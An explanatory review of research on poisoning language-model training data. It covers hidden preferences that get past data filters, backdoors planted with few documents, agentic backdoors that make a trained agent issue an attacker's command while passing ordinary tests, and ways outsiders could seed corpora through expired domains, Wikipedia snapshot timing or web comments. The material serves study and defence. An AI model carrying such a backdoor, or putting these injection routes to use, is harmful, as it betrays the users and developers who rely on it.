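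Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to a steering vector, a single direction that the student learns to add to its internal activity. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang and Anand (2026) built artificial sequences that matched how often the teacher used each number but ignored the order. Students trained on these sequences still picked up much of the teacher's preference, so number frequencies alone seem to transmit part of it.

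Transfer works much better when the teacher and student start from the same base model, but a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Contrary to early accounts, Tang and Anand found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. When Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million sequences, the one built on the teacher's base model named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, and the one from another model family did so in only a few percent.

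### Phantom Transfer

That dependence would limit an attacker, who may not know which model will train on the planted data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported a related attack that transfers between model families. Their datasets held up to 52,000 everyday requests with short answers, such as unit conversions and grammar corrections. Each dataset carried a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers had removed references to that subject.

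Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four models on this data and asked each one about its favourite religion, president and so on, in 50 different wordings. Models trained on clean data almost never named the subject, while those trained on poisoned data usually named it far more often. The size of this effect was hard to predict. In a further test, one model named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while another named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

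They then tried 11 defences that act on the data before training, including a control that deleted a random 10% of it. Some flagged unusual word frequencies, looked for outliers among the examples' embeddings, or had a language model judge each example. The strictest judge was given the subject and an explanation of how the attack worked. Another defence paraphrased every answer, and another used a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison. The table covers four of the defences and shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, named the subject after each.

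| Hidden preference | Random 10% deleted | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

None of the 11 defences stopped the attack reliably. The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples, and training on the rest still passed on the preference. Similar judges caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the filters did work. The classifier removed the preference for Stalin completely, but it needed labelled samples of the exact poison, which few real defenders would have.

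Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which seems too pessimistic for paraphrasing. Averaged over the four subjects, paraphrasing lowered the rate from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57% to 39% in the larger GPT-4.1. But each figure comes from a single trained model and about 50 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, and the rise for the United Kingdom may be partly noise.

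### Was the text really clean?

There is good evidence that the data still contained hints of the subject, which would make the result less surprising. In *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues acknowledge that their early datasets kept some references. The one that favoured Stalin, for example, was full of talk about forging ahead. They also say they don't know what the poison is, because the effect survived when they removed suspicious examples and, in a separate test, when every answer was reworded. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Conmy suspects that the filters missed looser associations, such as London with rain.

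Feng and colleagues tested this on the Catholicism data. About one example in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", which hints at the subject without naming it. When they replaced the original judge with a Google model, it rejected about half of the sampled examples containing these words, compared with 2% of the others. Students named Catholicism about half as often when trained on data filtered by the Google model. This was a single run, but it suggests a better filter can substantially weaken the attack without stopping it.

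The same study found that the attack was weaker on a small Google model when training could change all of the model's weights. After training on the poisoned data, the model mentioned Catholicism only 14% of the time, compared with more than 50% when training adjusted only a small add-on. Draganov and colleagues used add-ons for their main tests on open models, so their results may overstate the risk to a developer who retrains the whole model.

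Filtering can also fail when there is no attacker. Conmy trained a small Llama model on 20,000 answers from a Chinese model that often denies facts censored in China. A classifier flagged only four of the answers as touching on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts in a test on such topics, up from about 1% before training. Deleting data did little because there was almost nothing on these topics to delete. Adding 660 honest answers on them brought the figure down to around 5%.

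### Dilution and detection

Most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* contained only poison examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean ones, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poison examples. For instance, 2,000 poison examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. For some backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. A reader of their article on the science of data poisoning offered the plausible explanation that clean answers counteract a preference that shows up everywhere, but not a backdoor whose trigger they never contain.

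Feng and colleagues also found that dilution weakened the attack. When the share of poisoned data was smallest, the model behaved as if it had not been trained on the poison at all. The attack therefore looks like a poor way to influence a model through a few web pages. It is a more realistic threat to a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning dataset from someone else.

A large share of poison is also easier to detect, provided the defender looks at the dataset as a whole. Suppose the preference shifts the embedding of each answer by a small amount $\delta$ in one direction, while answers vary at random by a typical amount $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ answers leaves the shift unchanged but shrinks the random part, so the shift stands out by a factor of

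$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

If $\delta$ is 2% of $\sigma$, nobody could see the shift in a single answer. When 50,000 poisoned answers are averaged, the shift is about 4.5 times the remaining noise. If only a tenth of those answers were poisoned, the average shift would be a tenth as large, too small to distinguish from the noise.

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) applied this kind of averaging to the Phantom Transfer data. They averaged the embeddings of a dataset's answers, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same requests, and looked up the words in a large vocabulary nearest to the result. For one dataset with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, the nearest words included "telly" and "bloke".

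Jürß and Liò scored the method on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.83 when they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, and 0.46 when they didn't know which model that was. The method usually identifies the general topic, such as religion, but it can't determine whether the data is for or against that topic. They tested it only on datasets that were entirely poisoned.

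A developer can also examine the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference for Reagan simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another language model judge the answers. The judge reported something suspicious in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one.

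These audits did worse on a backdoor version of the attack, in which half of the training data was poisoned and the model favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. An auditor who never mentioned Reagan would have had little chance of seeing the preference. The attack worked much less well when Draganov and colleagues tried the reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger for a preference for Reagan.

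## How much poisoned text does it take to affect a large language model?

In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, an attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. Early work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, mostly on web text) also assumed that this share mattered, and that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus.

If attackers must poison a fixed share of the training text, larger models are safer because they train on more text. A share of 0.1% is 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, but 11 billion tokens in a corpus of 11 trillion. If a fixed number of documents is enough, attackers need no more documents for the larger corpus, and it offers more places to plant them.

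### Early estimates

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in all their main attacks. The product preferences and false facts they planted survived later training, as did two backdoors, one that made the model produce gibberish and another that made it repeat its confidential instructions. Safety training overwrote a third backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests.

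The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. With the trigger present, some models produced gibberish for every prompt. The backdoor still worked when Zhang and colleagues cut the share of poisoned tokens to 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. A 0.1% share was therefore the same amount of poison for every model, so comparing the sizes couldn't show whether the share of poisoned text or its absolute amount mattered.

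Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions with answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, they reported that as few as 100 poison examples made models misjudge texts that contained a chosen phrase, even in kinds of task that had no poison examples. But the training set had only about 5,000 examples, so 100 was also 2% of the data. Wan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their result doesn't show whether the effect depended on the number of poison examples or on their share of the data.

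With 100 poison examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as one with 770 million.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

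They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size three times with each amount of poison, producing 72 models in total.

Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues and measured its effect by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

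The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This 22-fold difference in the poisoned share had little effect on how well the attack worked.

The backdoor also appeared at roughly the same point in training for all model sizes, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents. Because the poison was spread evenly on average, models of different sizes that were halfway through training had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

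One objection is that model size and corpus size rose together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution by extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training models of the same size on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor worked about equally well across this fourfold range of clean text. But they did this only for the two smaller model sizes, so some cancelling could still have occurred in the larger ones.

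### Varying the share directly

Souly and colleagues next took a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, and resumed its training with poison that taught it a backdoor: switching from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% and measured how often the backdoor worked as training went on. It worked about equally often in models that had seen the same number of poison examples, whatever the share.

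The one exception was that the model needed more poison examples in total when Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch of training data. A model updates its weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates. Ten poison examples in one batch would then teach the model less than ten spread over several. This should rarely matter for poison on the web, which would be thinly scattered.

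They also resumed training from three Pythia checkpoints, taken roughly a quarter, half and almost all of the way through its original training. In each case, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough to plant the backdoor. The last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first but was no harder to poison.

Four full batches contain about 4,000 poison examples, far more than 250. Packing explains some of the difference, and the behaviour may too. The required number can differ greatly between attacks even if it stays constant as the corpus grows.

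### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mostly on how many were poisoned.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poison examples to pass 80% success with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate (the size of each training step) had a larger effect than the size of the training set. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poison examples needed from 20 to 90.

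Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results. With $n$ training examples, of which $\beta$ are poison, the attack success rate $A$ is roughly

$$A \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{\rho^{\beta}}$$

where $\rho$ is a fitted number a little below 1. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and success is close to zero. Each poison example shrinks the exponent, and success approaches 100%. Solving for the number of poison examples gives

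$$\beta \approx \frac{1}{\ln(1/\rho)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/A)}\right)$$

In the fitted formula, the amount of poison required depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it grows extremely slowly as the dataset grows. For 80% success, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required poison by only about 17%. Other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets. For the Pythia runs, the best fit didn't depend on dataset size at all.

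*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a tool-using model, that the number of poison examples determined whether a backdoor attack succeeded, but no attack succeeded with fewer than 750.

### Does the backdoor last?

Mixing clean text in with the poison did little to stop a backdoor, but further training on clean text weakened it. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. In one test it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the last.

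How quickly the backdoors weakened also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every backdoor had worked almost perfectly at the start. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which one makes a backdoor last longest.

The effect of data order is clearer in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to almost zero. Shuffling the same number of clean examples in with the poison barely reduced it, probably because later poisoned examples kept renewing the backdoor.

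Souly and colleagues also tried a simple imitation of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these training examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. The test favours the defender, though, because the training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do.

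The 72 gibberish models received no later training, so the main result shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor by the end of pretraining, but not that it would survive in a finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive later training, but the smallest amount of poison that clearly worked in their tests was 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, more than twice as much as the 250 documents contained.

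The pretraining backdoors also taught the model very simple behaviours. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, and switching language doesn't require precise output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

### A harder target

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more demanding and dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

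It survived all three stages of later training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, for two kinds of trigger. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | Stronger trigger | Weaker trigger |
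|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Measuring success over 32 tries makes sense for a widely used agent, since an attacker may need only one success, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single try, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the stronger trigger and 1.8% with the weaker one.

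The single-try figure also shows that the weaker trigger's successes were concentrated in a small share of prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so some of those prompts must have set off the backdoor repeatedly.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. After pretraining, for example, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

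Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so neither the amount nor the share of poison can explain why success rose with size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Success also depended heavily on how the poison was written. With another style of document at the same 0.1% share, the largest model's success rate with the stronger trigger was only 3.2%.

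### Smaller doses

Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, this time giving most models a corpus matched to their size, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 250 documents, the finished agent never issued the command, at any of the sizes and triggers they tried. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the results followed no clear pattern:

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Share of poison | Success in 32 tries |
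|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three figures are not similar, as they should be if count alone decided success. The middle-sized model has the highest figure, but the smallest should have it if share decided success, and the largest should if model size did. These differences may mostly reflect luck, because each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

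The largest model's results at even lower doses are similarly hard to interpret. The success rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, a difference of about six prompts in 1,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise. The backdoor still appeared, though very rarely, when one token in 200,000 was poisoned.

These runs show that 250 documents isn't a general threshold for poisoning a language model, though they don't contradict Souly and colleagues' result for backdoors that produce gibberish. A backdoor that makes an agent issue an exact command after extensive clean training seems to need far more documents.

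### How poison affects ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, with no trigger involved. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the share of poison, $\varepsilon$. They compared a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

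In these experiments, the damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned text, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$. Doubling the share doubles the damage if $a = 1$ and quadruples it if $a = 2$. The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, which standard theory doesn't explain.

A model with one adjustable number, $\theta$, shows why. Suppose clean data gives an error of $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and poison gives an error of $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Training on a mixture minimises

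$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}$$

and the lowest point is at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The error on clean data is then $\varepsilon^2/2$, so $a = 2$. Halder and colleagues prove that this generally holds for smooth errors near a well-defined minimum, because the error curve is flat at the bottom and a small shift costs very little. Another exponent therefore needs some other ingredient.

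Their proposed ingredient is rare but informative data. They built a simplified regression problem with $P$ unknown quantities and $D$ examples, each informative about only one quantity. Some clean examples carry far more information than others. The chance that a clean example's strength exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ makes extreme examples more common.

The learner limits the influence of any one example with a cap, $\tau$. Raising the cap preserves more of the information in rare, strong examples but lets each poison example do more harm. The best cap balances these effects, and the remaining damage depends on the amount of data per unknown quantity.

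When data is scarce, so that $P/D$ stays fixed as the problem grows, each quantity gets only a few examples. A single poison example can then cause a large error, since there is little clean data to outweigh it. The damage is

$$\Delta \approx K\tau^{-q} + C\varepsilon\tau^2$$

where $K$ and $C$ are constants. The first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from poison. Choosing the best cap gives $\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

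When data is ample, every quantity gets many clean examples and the poison is diluted before it can do much harm. The damage is then proportional to

$$\left(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau\right)^2$$

with constants $A$ and $B$, and the best cap gives $\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

For $q = 2$, the exponents are 1/2 with scarce data and 1 with ample data. Cutting the share of poison to a hundredth reduces the damage tenfold when data is scarce and a hundredfold when it is ample. The scarce-data case is more fragile in this sense whenever $q$ is above about 1.24. Simulations of the regression problem closely matched both predicted exponents.

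Real language models have no explicit cap, but Halder and colleagues argue that training time plays the same role, because a model learns some patterns quickly and others only after very long training. Stopping training cuts off the patterns that are learned slowly, much as the cap cuts off extreme examples.

Researchers trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on two kinds of poison, gibberish and text that switched to French. Both gave approximate power laws on clean text, but the exponent changed with model size and during training. With random gibberish, larger models had higher exponents when each was measured at a standard training length for its size.

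This supports the theory less strongly than the simulations do. The theory allows the exponent to fall during training in smaller models and rise in larger ones, but Halder and colleagues used the measured behaviour to decide which case applied to which models. They also assumed that training had lasted about as long as the theory requires. They checked for the predicted mix of fast and slow patterns in only one small model, where the measurements were consistent with the prediction.

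The theory doesn't predict whether a backdoor will work. A backdoor can succeed while damage to ordinary text is too small to measure, as the agents' benchmark scores show. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies and warn that their power law may not hold for very small shares.

### Count, share and model size

The number of poisoned examples may matter in some studies and their share of the training data in others because clean data counteracts a general preference but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. A simple invented model shows how this would work. Let $s$ be the strength of the behaviour, from 0 to 1. Each poisoned example closes a fraction $p$ of the remaining gap to 1, and each clean example removes a fraction $c$ of the strength.

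If clean data has no effect on the behaviour, $c = 0$ and the strength after $N$ poison examples is

$$s = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is 1%, 100 poison examples give a strength of 0.63 and 250 give 0.92. The formula doesn't include the amount of clean data.

If clean data does weaken the behaviour, the strength eventually settles where gains and losses balance:

$$s = \frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)c}$$

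The strength now depends only on the share of examples that are poisoned, not on the total number of examples. When $c$ is a tenth of $p$, a 10% share gives a strength of 0.53 and a 1% share gives 0.09.

A backdoor with a rare trigger is close to the first case, and a preference like those in *Phantom Transfer* is closer to the second. Real backdoors don't fit the first case exactly, because further clean training weakened the ones in Pythia. Clean text must therefore have some effect on them even when it doesn't contain the trigger.

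This contrast resembles the one Halder and colleagues draw between scarce and ample data. In both contrasts, a poison example does more harm when there is little clean data to counteract it. But their theory concerns damage to ordinary text, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

The evidence on model size is more mixed. Wan et al. and Hu et al. found larger models easier to poison, while Zhang et al. saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that leaked instructions. Souly et al. found little difference between sizes. When Graf et al. planted preferences between rival names, their larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning.

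These studies differ in ways that could each change the answer. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more text, while Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same amount. Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor right after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three further training stages. A larger model might learn a backdoor no faster than a smaller one but keep it longer, or the reverse, depending on the behaviour and the later training.

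Researchers also haven't tested pretraining attacks at anything near the scale of the largest chatbots. The largest corpus in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, and a corpus of 11 trillion tokens is 42 times larger. Nothing in the results suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed would start to grow between those sizes, so developers would be unwise to rely on corpus size for protection against simple backdoors.

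## Can an outsider get text into a training corpus?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that developers collect it and their filters keep it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to study whether an outsider could reliably get poison into a training set, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They found two weaknesses in how developers share large datasets.

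### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The first weakness affects collections of captioned images. These are often too large or too legally awkward to distribute, so the compilers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. The image at an address may have changed since the compilers saw it. An attacker can exploit this by replacing images, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. The attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that lapsed when their owners stopped paying.

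In each of ten such datasets, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. Older lists had more lapsed domains. Lapsed domains hosted 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of faces, compared with 0.3% in a 2022 collection of 2.3 billion images.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests that arrived, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million images and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of tests.

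The second weakness matters more for language models. Many developers train on Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots for download. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied, leaving editors little time to remove the change. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

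"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" uses records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates range from about 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on editing and its bans on abusive users would keep a real attack far below these figures.

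Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. A downloader can discard any image that doesn't match its code. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that their owners have only resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the images still online. Three datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes.

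For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

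Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset they found a single domain that had a new owner and now served different images. The owner was a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which has no trusted original to compare a page with. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach this part of the corpus by leaving comments on other people's pages. They split the chance of success into three parts:

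$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the earlier stages. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 archived pages for comment sections. They then replaced comments in the archived copies with planted text averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites.

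| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together keep 5.5% of pages, so the overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The planted text made little difference to whether pages passed the filters. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, and using a language model to revise the planted comments over several rounds didn't significantly improve their survival. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment probably has little effect on the score.

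At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor described earlier. But those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a 37.5-word comment has roughly 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text.

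The 3.4% figure also overstates an attacker's chances, because it includes pages that have comments but don't let strangers post them. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If those pages survive filtering as often as the others, the overall figure falls to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, though Graf and colleagues couldn't measure by how much. An attacker who chose pages carefully would do better than one who chose at random.

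The estimate is also specific to one crawl and one set of filters. AI companies run their own crawlers and rarely publish their filtering rules.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that an attacker can't get text into Common Crawl by buying ads that networks place automatically on other people's pages. Of more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, 93% were empty containers, because an ad appears only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. None of the slots contained a text ad.

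Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate embedded document whose text didn't become part of the page. About 6% of the ad units added text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. The test didn't cover sponsored articles or other ads that a site's owner approves.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

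| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger for answering harmful requests | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by repeated instructions | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore removed nearly all of the gibberish, the kind of poison with the strongest evidence that a small fixed dose works. It was much less effective against ordinary claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. For harmful requests, rewriting removed most of the triggers, but 70% of the harmful answers survived. That would disable the backdoor but leave harmful text in the corpus.

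### From planted claims to model preferences

The table covers all five model sizes in Graf and colleagues' experiment on rival companies, described earlier. It shows how many percentage points the poison added to each model's preference for the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
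|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lower dose, larger models shifted more before fine-tuning, possibly because they saw more poison. They trained on proportionally more text, so a 0.001% share was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. At the higher dose, every model shifted by about 20 points, which looks like a ceiling.

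After fine-tuning, a hundredfold difference in the dose of poisoned text had little effect on the two largest models. Plain text worked about as well as text laid out as a conversation before fine-tuning, but afterwards it had no visible effect on the two largest models (0.1 and −0.3 points).

Comments probably could not supply the 0.1% dose. If an average page has 1,000 tokens and 0.13% of pages carry one 50-token comment, the poison makes up 0.0065% of the corpus. Even that estimate assumes the attacker has tried to comment on every page in the crawl. The lowest dose in the table is therefore the most realistic, and it had little effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

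### Training effects and search effects

Most real-world reports of "poisoned" chatbots start with a false answer, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone why the model gave it. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so planted text can change an answer without changing the model.

New text usually takes months to reach a finished model through training, so how soon a chatbot repeats it is one clue to whether it came from the training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, so despite the title of Schneier's piece, they almost certainly found it through search.

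An answer that links to the planted page probably came from search rather than the model's training data, though an answer without links may have come from search too. If a company can correct the answer within days, that also suggests it didn't need to retrain the model. The most direct check is to ask the same question with search turned off. A better test is for researchers to train two copies of a model, one with the suspect text and one without, and compare their answers.

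### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

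Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which means text found by search. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which also points to search. Some coverage, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), instead attributed the network's effect on chatbots to training.

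An academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, disputed how often the problem occurs and what causes it. In April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

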